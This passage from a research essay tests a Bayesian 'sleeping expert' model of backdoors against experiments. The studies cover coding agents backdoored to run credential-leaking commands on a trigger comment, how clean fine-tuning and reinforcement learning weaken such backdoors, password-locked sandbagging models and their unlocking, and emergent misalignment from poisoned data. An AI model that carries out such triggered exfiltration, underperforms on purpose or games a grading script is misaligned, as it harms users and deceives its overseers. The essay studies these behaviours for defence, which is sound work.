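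The shape of the decline fits neither kind of expert. With a full-time hypothesis that has a constant handicap on ordinary text, the success rate would stay near the ceiling for a long time and then collapse. A logarithmic decline is fastest at the beginning and then keeps slowing, so the rate falls about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000. Many backdoor experts with different handicaps could approximate this curve, since the worst would disappear early and the best would linger, but then the backdoor's strength would no longer be a single number.

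During the same clean training, the model quickly stopped misbehaving on near-triggers, while its response to the exact trigger faded slowly. Prediction 3 describes this pattern for training that corrects near-triggers. This training wasn't designed to correct them, but it may have done so by accident. Two billion tokens of varied text contain many odd or Latin-looking phrases, and a broad backdoor expert would be awake for some of them and lose weight there. If so, a backdoor that an attacker plants early in pretraining will be harder to find by the end, because the model will no longer misbehave on the near-triggers that might have revealed it.

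The most direct test of the one-number claim compared backdoors with nearly equal success rates at the start of clean training. They faded at different speeds, and two of the curves crossed. A mixture can't produce that. Let $x_t$ and $z_t$ be the odds in favour of two backdoors after $t$ clean examples. If both models see the same data and follow the same rule, each example multiplies both odds by the same factor $c_t$:

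$$x_{t+1} = c_t\,x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = c_t\,z_t.$$

The ratio $x_t/z_t$ never changes, even if the factor differs from one example to the next, so the backdoor that starts out stronger stays stronger. Success rates near the ceiling can hide large differences in weight, which could explain why one backdoor lasts longer than another that looks equally strong. But hidden differences could not explain why the backdoor with the visibly higher rate later has the visibly lower one, because the rate always rises with the odds.

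The argument holds for Bayes's rule and for any other rule under which the stronger of two backdoors remains stronger after one more clean example. If the curves really cross, the models must differ in something besides the backdoor's strength that affects how fast the backdoor fades. The pirate experiments also suggested this, because their backdoors disappeared from the model's behaviour and later came back.

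However, the researchers caution that they had only three data points. When two backdoors begin at nearly the same strength, measurement error alone could make their curves appear to cross. A stronger test would need many more backdoors, planted in different ways and matched at an intermediate success rate, with repeated runs for each.

Fine-tuning weakened backdoors much more than pretraining did. In the Llama experiments where the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The team also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by giving models German questions paired with English answers, which taught them to use English in general rather than to ignore the trigger. After 100 such pairs, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30 per cent in a GPT-3.5-Turbo model that had learned it from 90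 or 180 triggered examples. In a version of Pythia with the same kind of backdoor, 250 training steps reduced the rate almost to zero.

Prediction 2 fails badly in these cases. The backdoor expert would have been asleep for all of this training, yet the backdoor disappeared about as fast as it had formed. The German questions evidently changed how readily the model writes German, with or without the trigger. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't affect the behaviour in this way, and the decay that did occur during ordinary pretraining may come from gradient steps on other text disturbing parameters that the backdoor also uses.

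## Coding agents whose backdoors fade under ordinary fine-tuning

A developer may download a model without knowing it is backdoored and train it further for a particular job, on data that never contains the trigger. Prediction 2 is that this training leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on coding agents, which are language models that work through software problems over many turns by reading files, editing them and running commands. The training removed most of the triggered behaviour.

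### Attack success through two stages of training

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three open Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that leaks credentials when a certain comment appeared in the text it was reading. They planted it using 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same coding session twice, once with the comment and the harmful command, and once without the comment and with a normal next action.

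The fine-tuning that followed used 5,000 successful sessions without the trigger. It ran for 3,000 updates of eight sessions, so each model went through the data nearly five times. The models then had 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with a reward for fixing the problem and partial credit for coming close. No software problem appeared in more than one of the sets used for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing.

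The team tested the model on the opening parts of 100 sessions, each on a different problem, with and without the trigger. The model continued each one once, always choosing the most probable token. A continuation counted as a success only if it actually called the harmful command.

| Parameters | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
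| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

With 100 triggered sessions, a measured rate of 20 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 29 per cent, and a measured rate of 7 per cent with a true rate of about 3 to 14 per cent. The one-point changes in the last column could therefore be sampling noise, and the results don't distinguish the smallest model from the largest. The fall from 100 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

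How far the backdoor fades depends a lot on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment that used the same procedure but divided the sessions differently, the rate after fine-tuning was 40 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent for the 3-billion one. The data sets in that version partly overlapped, although the test set shared only one complete session with the data used to plant the backdoor and none with the fine-tuning data. Another reservation about the largest model's figures is that planting the backdoor had already cut its score on a standard coding benchmark from 101 solved tasks out of 300 to 20.

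Zhan and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same sessions, which lowered the rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. They then made two copies of the model from near the end of that run. One copy continued on the old sessions and stayed at 16 per cent for 800 updates. The other trained on 4,871 new sessions and reached 2 per cent after 3,100 updates. The fresh data may have caused the larger drop, but the new sessions were also failed attempts rather than successful ones, and that copy trained for longer.

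### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain the fading with a formula. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters. The backdoor loss $L_b(\theta)$ is the average log loss on the harmful response to triggered prompts, so a strong backdoor has a low loss. The clean loss $L_c(\theta)$ is the average log loss on clean data. The gradients of these losses, $g_b$ and $g_c$, list the slope of each loss with respect to each parameter.

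A training step on clean data moves the parameters against the clean gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_c.$$

When the parameters change by a small amount $\delta$, the backdoor loss changes by about $g_b \cdot \delta$, which is each slope times the change in its parameter, added up. Putting in $\delta = -\eta\, g_c$ gives

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\; g_b \cdot g_c.$$

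If the inner product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, whereas a positive inner product means the step strengthens the backdoor even though the data is clean. Prediction 2 requires the inner product to be zero at every step.

In a mixture of one backdoor expert and one normal expert, the product is zero or very nearly zero by construction, because every term in the sum has a factor that small. The backdoor expert is asleep on clean data, so the slope of the clean loss with respect to its weight is zero. The clean loss does depend on the normal expert's predictions, but these hardly affect the backdoor loss as long as the backdoor expert dominates on triggered prompts.

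Zhan and colleagues divided the product by the length of the backdoor gradient and found −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. All three values are negative, so the formula gives the right direction for each model. The measurements used ordinary coding sessions that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests a general conflict between the backdoor and normal coding. The 7-billion-parameter model, which kept most of its backdoor, has the least negative value. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the scale may not be comparable between networks of different sizes.

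The formula describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Both gradients change over thousands of updates, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, so the initial sign can't determine the final result of training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, report a case where the sign gives the wrong prediction. Clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task reduced a simple backdoor's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, although the similarity between the two gradients was positive, at 0.20. They computed gradients with respect to the last hidden layer's activations rather than the network's parameters, so their figure may not have the same sign as the product in the formula.

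### Three networks that behave alike

A network with two parameters, $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, is enough to show what the product depends on. On a clean prompt, the log-odds of a good answer are $a + b = 2$, which is a probability of 0.88. The table gives three possible formulas, in terms of $a$ and $b$, for the log-odds of the bad answer on a triggered prompt. All three give log-odds of 4, a probability of 0.98 and a backdoor loss of 0.0181.

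For log loss, each slope is minus the probability of the wrong answer times the parameter's coefficient. The clean loss therefore has a slope of −0.119 for both parameters. In the first network, where the log-odds of the bad answer are $0.5a - 2.5b$, the slopes of the backdoor loss are −0.009 and 0.045. The inner product is

$$(-0.119)(-0.009) + (-0.119)(0.045) \approx -0.0043.$$

With a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts that one clean step will raise the backdoor loss by 0.0043, to 0.0224. The exact result is 0.0230.

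| Log-odds of the bad answer | $g_b \cdot g_c$ | Backdoor loss after one clean step | Probability of the bad answer after 200 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5a - 2.5b$ | −0.0043 | 0.0230 | 0.50 |
| $a - b$ | 0 | 0.0181 | 0.98 |
| $1.5a + 0.5b$ | +0.0043 | 0.0143 | 0.9997 |

The network in the middle row behaves like a sleeping expert, even though clean and triggered prompts share both of its parameters. Clean training moves $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. A backdoor can therefore survive clean training without its own parameters, if that training moves the shared parameters in a direction that doesn't affect it.

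Before training, the three networks give identical probabilities on both prompts, so describing them as mixtures gives the backdoor expert 98 per cent of the weight in each. That description cannot be used to predict that clean training would halve the first network's backdoor and strengthen the third's, because the effect of training depends on how the two behaviours share parameters, which a mixture does not represent.

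The first network's decline also slows, because the clean gradient shrinks as the clean answers improve. Its log-odds fall from 4 to 2 in about 24 steps, then take roughly 175 more to reach zero. This slowdown resembles the slow, roughly logarithmic decay of the German backdoor in Pythia. The shrinking gradient might also explain why the coding agent's backdoor hardly changed during further training on sessions the agent had already seen five times, then fell to 2 per cent during training on new ones, though nobody has tested this.

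### How much a hidden weight could explain

The best defence of the mixture model is the one already raised for Pythia. Backdoors with different weights can all have success rates near 100%, and a backdoor with more weight should last longer under fine-tuning.

The measurements from Zhan and colleagues support the first half of this. They define a backdoor's strength $S$ as minus the logarithm of its loss, apart from a small constant for numerical stability. For the three models, $S$ was 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. If the backdoor expert's share of the weight is $s$, the loss is at least $-\ln s$, so these values imply odds in the expert's favour of at least 13,000, 54,000 and 22,000 to 1. The team also made variants of one backdoored model with strengths from 2.25 to 16.08, which correspond to average probabilities of the harmful response from 0.90 to 0.9999999. If the model always chose the most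 probable token, the backdoor's success rate would look like 100 per cent across most of that range.

Strength also affected survival. Among variants whose initial gradient product was close to zero, the weakest kept a success rate of only 23 per cent after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. (These comparisons used the earlier division of the data, with at least two fine-tuning runs for each variant.)

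A full-time conditional hypothesis with a slight handicap on clean sessions can account for this fading, but a sleeping expert still can't. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the log-odds had to fall by about 10.9 over 24,000 presentations of a session. That requires a handicap of 0.00045 per session, meaning the hypothesis assigns each session 99.95 per cent of the probability that its rival does. Such a handicap would be hard for an experimenter to detect, and a stronger hypothesis would take longer to fade under it.

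This version fits the results poorly after the first 3,000 updates. With a constant handicap, the next 3,100 updates should have taken the odds from about even to roughly 1 in 80,000 and eliminated the backdoor, but its rate fell only from 20 to 17 per cent. A single weight also cannot easily sustain a rate like 20 per cent when the model always chooses its most probable token. If the experts' predictions vary between prompts, some prompts could stop triggering the backdoor before others, but only while the odds are near even.

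The fading cannot plausibly be explained by a backdoor expert that was broader than the trigger. Ordinary coding sessions would wake such an expert and correct it, but by the formula for near-triggers, this correction multiplies the miss rate by only $1/(1-n)$, where $n$ is the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary sessions. For correction to raise the misses from fewer than one in ten thousand to 80 per cent or more, the agent would have had to issue the harmful command in about 99.99 per cent or more of ordinary sessions, whereas a backdoored agent behaves normally in most of them.

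The effect of the gradient product is the most serious problem for the sleeping-expert model. Zhan and colleagues compared variants whose strengths were nearly equal, between 12.8 and 13.0 in one group and between 14.5 and 14.8 in another. In both groups, survival usually but not always rose with the product. A hidden weight can't explain differences between variants that have the same weight. Giving each variant its own handicap would only rename the measured product, because nothing in the mixture determines the handicaps. The team could hold each factor only approximately constant while varying the other, and the evidence leaves their separate causal contributions open.

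Part of the defence still holds in a modified form, because a success rate of 7 per cent doesn't prove that training has erased 93 per cent of the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* described backdoors that disappeared from a model's behaviour and later returned. Zhan and colleagues did not try to bring their backdoor back. If it did return, one weight would again be too few to describe the network.

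### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Prediction 2 does not distinguish between kinds of trigger-free training, but fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. In some tests the remainder grew. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, the largest model's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, though with 100 sessions this could be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate in the same kind of test rose from 51 to 70 per cent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved how these increases happened and whether they would recur.

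The simplest explanation of the difference is that reinforcement learning hardly moved the parameters. Its peak learning rate was a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many updates. In the formula, the change in backdoor loss is proportional to the learning rate, so even a strongly negative product would have had little effect. Testing this would require runs with the learning rates swapped, and the team reports none.

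Whatever remains of the backdoor after 3,000 updates may also simply be hard to remove. The longer fine-tuning run partly supports this, since another 3,100 updates at the higher learning rate removed only three more percentage points. Compared with that run, the 20 per cent that survived reinforcement learning looks much less unusual. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the freshly planted backdoor, while its rate is still 100 per cent.

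A third explanation is that reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the model learns from outputs it has just generated. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this for ordinary skills by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better than fine-tuning did.

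They found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. On-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model because it only reweights outputs that the model already produces fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning on the image task when the dataset was built to keep the divergence as small as possible, so the training method matters less than the outputs it teaches.

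*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same cause and rules out two others: the explicit penalty for moving away from the original model and the algorithm's scoring of outputs relative to one another. Fine-tuning substantially reduced forgetting when the model regenerated the examples at every pass through the data, but not when the initial model generated them only once.

These results may well carry over to backdoors, since a backdoor is also an old behaviour that the new data don't exercise. But neither experiment involved a backdoor. Both measured general abilities built up over large amounts of earlier training, whereas the coding agents had learned their backdoor in 1,000 updates. A direct test would be to fine-tune a backdoored agent on its own successful sessions, at the usual learning rate, and see how much of the backdoor remains.

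### Other measurements of survival

Two other groups found that reinforcement learning leaves agents' backdoors largely intact. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that use software tools or browse the web and leak user data when they see a trigger. Rewarding these agents for completing tasks improved their performance without removing the backdoor. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with both of their triggers. The weaker trigger's rate was 13.1 per cent after fine-tuning, 13.8 per cent after preference training and 10.5 per cent after reinforcement learning, again with 32 attempts per prompt.

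These figures don't conflict with the large drop in the coding agents, because Hu and colleagues' test could not detect their backdoor at full strength before fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning has less consistent effects. Cui and colleagues report that common kinds of backdoor lose 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that operates software tools. The researchers planted one backdoor, then trained the model on a second with a different trigger and action. The second round never contained the first trigger but still erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Others weakened or persisted, and in 19 runs the old trigger set off the new action.

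A pool of separate sleeping experts would have kept all the original backdoors. However, the second round taught the model another backdoor, so it was not ordinary training. In the training data, the model also announced each trigger with a set phrase before acting. Triggers of the same type, such as two place names, shared a phrase, so the new action could easily replace the original one. When both triggers were of the same type, the original action never persisted.

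Older theoretical work helps explain why the results vary so much. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes any backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so clean training ends in the same place wherever it starts. The losses of large networks don't have this shape. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked four attacks through plain fine-tuning and found that the models often stayed in a region of low backdoor loss.

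A mixture of sleeping experts doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition either, since changing the backdoor expert's weight has no effect on the clean loss. In the coding agents, the clean loss did change along the backdoor gradient, and at all three sizes it decreased in the direction away from the backdoor.

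## Hidden behaviour that spreads beyond its trained trigger

Clean fine-tuning weakened the coding agents' backdoors, but in other networks, training without the trigger has brought out hidden behaviour on prompts where it used to be absent. Under Prediction 6, training outside a wake set cannot widen it, so this can happen only if the new data wake an expert whose wake set was already wide. The spread would count against the prediction if it happened while every expert responsible for the behaviour was asleep, or if it were much faster than the weights allow.

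### Unlocking a model without its password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose hidden behaviour is competence. A password-locked model answers well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. The team wanted to know whether developers testing for dangerous abilities could bring out one that a model doesn't normally display.

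To lock a model, they fine-tuned it to imitate strong answers when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In the coding task, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the weak ones from a 1-billion-parameter model. The other main tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining the mistakes in faulty code. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

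In the simplest sleeping-expert description, a strong expert wakes only for the password and a weak expert is always awake. On a demonstration without the password, only the weak expert is awake, so it keeps its weight. This description predicts that such demonstrations will have no effect.

A single demonstration, repeated over many epochs, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that need long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. One solved problem can't teach a network to program, so the network must already have had the ability behind the lock.

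Adding a third expert that gives strong answers to every prompt helps only a little. It would be awake for the demonstrations and could gain weight from them, but it would start with almost no weight after training on the locking data. Greenblatt and colleagues used 40 per cent of 3,837 coding problems for locking, or about 1,500. If each problem appeared once without the password, and each weak answer counted against the third expert as much as a correct demonstration counts for it, unlocking should take about 1,500 presentations of a correct answer. Showing one answer a hundred times provides only a fifteenth of that number.

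A Bayesian who expects the source of the data to change can do better, as in Mixing Past Posteriors, a method that Koolen and colleagues explained with sleeping experts. If each round returned a thousandth of the weight to the weighting held before the lock, the always-strong expert would never fall much below one in a thousand, and three demonstrations, each favouring it by a factor of 16, would put it ahead. The amount of locking data would then hardly matter, but in a small-scale version of the experiment, models locked with more data were harder to unlock. There, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning, though still not many.

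Restoring one ability usually restored others too. The team fine-tuned locked models on 512 correct answers from a single subject or difficulty level. Performance on the other subjects or levels usually rose as high as when the 512 answers came from the whole range, although multiple-choice results varied by subject. Unlocking also spread between coding and mathematics in a model locked on both.

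This happened even when each subject had its own password. If each password had a separate sleeping expert, answers about biology would leave the law expert asleep and its weight unchanged. The separate passwords hid ability less reliably to begin with, especially when the model had to tell easy mathematics from hard. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correctness in general may be more salient to the network than correctness in biology.

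A sanity check came closest to a pure test of prediction 6. The team fine-tuned the locked models on the weak answers themselves. This training contains neither the password nor the hidden ability, yet correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, where the mixtures above predict no change or a fall. Similarly, training on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, raised correctness above Llama-7B's own level.

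Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations. In one method, the team had the model write 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It helped much less with mathematics when the model imitated a very weak partner, because there were almost no correct solutions to reward.

These 2024 results come from small models with a simple password lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of acquired goals or their own reasoning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes password-locked models as easy to unlock by prompting or further training, and adds training stages that make its own models more resistant to both. How readily a hidden ability spreads therefore depends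 on how the developers hid it, and a fixed wake set doesn't represent that dependence.

The ability can also be recovered without the password or any change to the model's parameters. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), supplying the first part of the answer partly restores it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that altering the network's internal activity worked as well as fine-tuning in eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In locked models released by another group, the method recovered 99 per cent of the missing performance in one but only 44 per cent in another, while altering the activity in a random direction recovered almost none.

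### Cues that were never triggers in training

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. A model with an inductive backdoor responds to a trigger that is absent from its fine-tuning data, unlike a locked model, whose training data includes the password.

Clarke and colleagues took their archaic bird names from one of the Betley group's experiments on how behaviour spreads. Betley's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names drawn from 208 in Audubon's book that are no longer in use. The model then took on a broad 19th-century persona and even stated that the United States has 38 states. The effect was much weaker in open models until Clarke and colleagues added clean examples. In Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, this raised the rate of this behaviour for the user Michael from at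 most 10 per cent to 77.3 per cent and left it low for other users.

An expert that wakes only for requests about birds would be asleep when someone asks how many states there are, so a mixture with that wake set predicts a modern answer. A wider wake set would not be enough to fix this, because the fine-tuning data contained old names and nothing about American history. The expert's predictions would also have to extend to new subjects.

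Another experiment by Betley's group fits the mixture better. They taught a model a persona from 90 examples that contained a trigger, and the persona also appeared without the trigger. When they added 3,000 ordinary answers that the model had written itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger. The same thing happens in a pool where one expert adopts the persona everywhere and another adopts it only after the trigger, because the ordinary answers eliminate the first expert but not the second.

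An overlapping group, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), tested new cues in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked eight general questions, each in a version that mentioned fish or the sea and a matched version that did not, and sampled 100 answers to each. In a second experiment, they trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The test questions had nothing to do with programming, but in one condition they used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to make the model write its answer as a Python string.

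Clarke and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B. In their poisoned examples, the system prompt contained only an instruction to pass the grading script, and the assistant gamed the criterion used to score it. The test prompt resembled this instruction but didn't describe the gaming. Poisoned examples made up 20 per cent of the training data in all the rows below.

| Model and poisoned data | New cue in the test prompt | Misaligned answers with cue | Comparison |
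|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 0% on a road trip |
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Quick money in the maritime industry | 4.3% | 0% for quick money in general |
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% | 0% for an ordinary dinner party |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% | Below 0.4% without the instruction |
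| GPT-4.1, insecure code | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% | Below 2.1% without the instruction |
| Qwen3-8B, gaming the score | Similar system prompt | 9.5% | 5.0% in the untrained model |

If the experts' wake sets cover only fish recipes, coding requests and the exact grading instruction, a mixture predicts that each rate with the cue will match its comparison. The Python results differ greatly from this prediction, and the fish results differ less. The dinner-party figure is based on very few answers. All three results are still compatible with prediction 6, because a wider expert, such as one that wakes for anything to do with the sea, would have been awake for the poisoned recipes and gained weight from them. But the theory doesn't specify whether the pool contains such an expert or how much prior weight it has.

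Dubiński and colleagues also found a pattern that the mixture can explain. They trained models on insecure code alone, which made them misbehave widely, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After the chat training, the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the code. In a mixture, the chat would eliminate an expert that misbehaves everywhere and leave one that is awake only on code-like prompts.

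A small image classifier provides a stricter test, because the clean data themselves caused the spread. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The classifier then identified 9.8 per cent of patched test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5 per cent, but the classifier identified at most 0.3 per cent of the same test digits as 7 when they had no patch. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate for patched images to 6.2 per cent.

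A sleeping expert for the patch would be asleep on all the clean images, and any expert for the digits 0 to 4 would lose its weight to the normal expert. The misclassification rate for a patched 8 should then have fallen, but it rose. Full-time conditional hypotheses predict this rise, for the same reason as with the German number lists. The result contradicts the strict form of Prediction 6, which applies only to sleeping experts.

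### A family of triggers with one prior

A Bayesian would naturally reply that most of these results refute only a pool of unrelated experts. If the pool contains a family of related rules, evidence for a rule on some inputs is also evidence about untested inputs.

For example, suppose a trigger depends on the year in the prompt, which ranges from 2021 to 2030. The training data has good responses for 2021, 2022 and 2023, bad ones for 2026, 2027 and 2028, and none for the other four years. There are enough examples to leave no doubt about the six years covered. If each year independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a trigger before training, the chance of misbehaviour in 2030 is still 1 per cent afterwards.

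Now give one-thousandth of the prior to a family of eleven equally likely rules of the form "misbehave from year $c$ on", where $c$ runs from 2021 to 2031. (With $c = 2031$ the rule never applies.) Three of the rules fit the training data, those starting in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the family gives the observed pattern a probability of $3/11$. The separate rules give it a probability of $0.01^3 \times 0.99^3$, or about one in a million. The odds in favour of the family are therefore

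$$\frac{0.001 \times 3/11}{0.999 \times 0.01^3 \times 0.99^3} \approx 281.$$

The family now has 99.6 per cent of the weight, shared equally among its three surviving rules.

| Year in the prompt | Misbehaviour, separate rules only | Misbehaviour, with the family |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 33% |
| 2025 | 1% | 66% |
| 2029 or 2030 | 1% | 99.6% |

The model misbehaves in 2030 although that year never appeared in training, which makes 2030 an inductive trigger. Each rule still has the same range of years, but weight has moved to rules whose range was wide from the start. Prediction 6 therefore remains true of each rule but is little help in predicting what the network will do.

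The same reply works with characters in place of years. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. It predicts that training on a response to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. Someone who uses obsolete bird names probably lives in the 19th century, when the country had fewer states. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a related account, in which fine-tuning revises an estimate of the kind of author who produced the data.

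Unlike a list of triggers, this prior explains why behaviour would spread to subjects that the training data never mention. It explains less about the password-locked models, where about 1,500 weak answers were already evidence against any hypothesis that the model answers well without the password.

### Whether such a prior predicts anything

The year example gives a definite answer for 2030 only because it specifies the family. If the family instead consists of the eight possible runs of three consecutive years, only the run from 2026 to 2028 fits the training data, and the chance of misbehaviour in 2030 is close to zero. If the pool contains both families, each with one-thousandth of the prior, the chance is 68 per cent. Since the training examples are the same in all three cases, anyone who chooses the family after seeing how the model behaves in 2030 can explain whatever it did.

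The reply is more than a restatement only if it names the family beforehand. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) did roughly this, and its prediction failed. The paper used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to add a backdoor triggered by a citation of one section of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". It predicted that the adapter would learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because this would take less room than memorising the exact string. Tests of 42 candidate prefixes in ten categories suggested that the adapter had learned something narrower. A preference for simple rules is probably the most common way of choosing a prior, and here it led to the wrong family.

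The character-based account explains why inoculation prompting works, but it also has trouble with the method. Developers use inoculation prompting when they cannot remove bad examples from their training data. They put an instruction before the examples that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues treat bad behaviour on request as evidence of obedience rather than malice, so the Assistant's character should stay intact.

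The inoculated model mostly behaves well on ordinary prompts. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt set off the misbehaviour even when they had the opposite meaning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, confirmed this with prompts that negated the instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. An obedient character wouldn't treat a prohibition as a request. One can add hypotheses about wording to the prior, but then the characters explain less of the behaviour. Riché and colleagues found fewer of these triggers when they used a removable adapter rather than a prompt to induce the bad behaviour during training.

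Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, that a measurement made before training predicts how far a behaviour spreads. They suppose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour everywhere, and local personas that particular system prompts bring out. A behaviour learned under a system prompt should then spread widely if the prompt is close to the default, and stay confined to that prompt if it is distant. They measured this distance before any fine-tuning, by comparing the network's average internal activity under each prompt with its average activity under no system prompt.

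Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and praising the user's wrong answers. The distance correlated with how narrowly the behaviour stayed with its prompt, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B (about half of the variation) and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also deliberately changed the distance by training the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would under none. Behaviours they later taught under that prompt spread further. For flattery, the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6.

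This is a real prediction, and the reply usefully suggests where to look. However, the measured distance describes the network's activity, not a prior probability. An account based on shared parameters, like the one that explained the coding agents, would also predict that training spreads between prompts the network processes in similar ways.

The Bayesian reply does have a quantitative consequence that needs no access to the prior. Consider a model that learns unsafe medical advice. Let $b$ be the weight of a broad hypothesis, "unsafe on everything", $n$ the weight of a narrow one, "unsafe on medicine", and $h$ the weight of a harmless one. Unsafe medical answers support the broad and narrow hypotheses equally, so the ratio $\rho = b/(b+n)$ keeps its prior value throughout training. If the hypotheses are full-time, the unsafe rates on medicine and on some other subject, say home repairs,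 obey

$$p_{\text{repairs}} = \rho\, p_{\text{medicine}}.$$

If they are sleeping experts, the narrow one is asleep for questions about repairs, and the same relation holds between the odds instead of the rates. In both cases, we can measure $\rho$ in one fine-tuned model and use it to predict the spread in every later model with the same prior.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject, varied the amount and settings of training, and measured the behaviour in other subjects. They plotted the rates on a probit scale, which converts each rate to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. For each pair of subjects, the points from all five models fell roughly on one straight line. When they predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the median $R^2$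 (the share of variation that the prediction explains) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One would expect such agreement if similar pre-training data had given the models similar priors.

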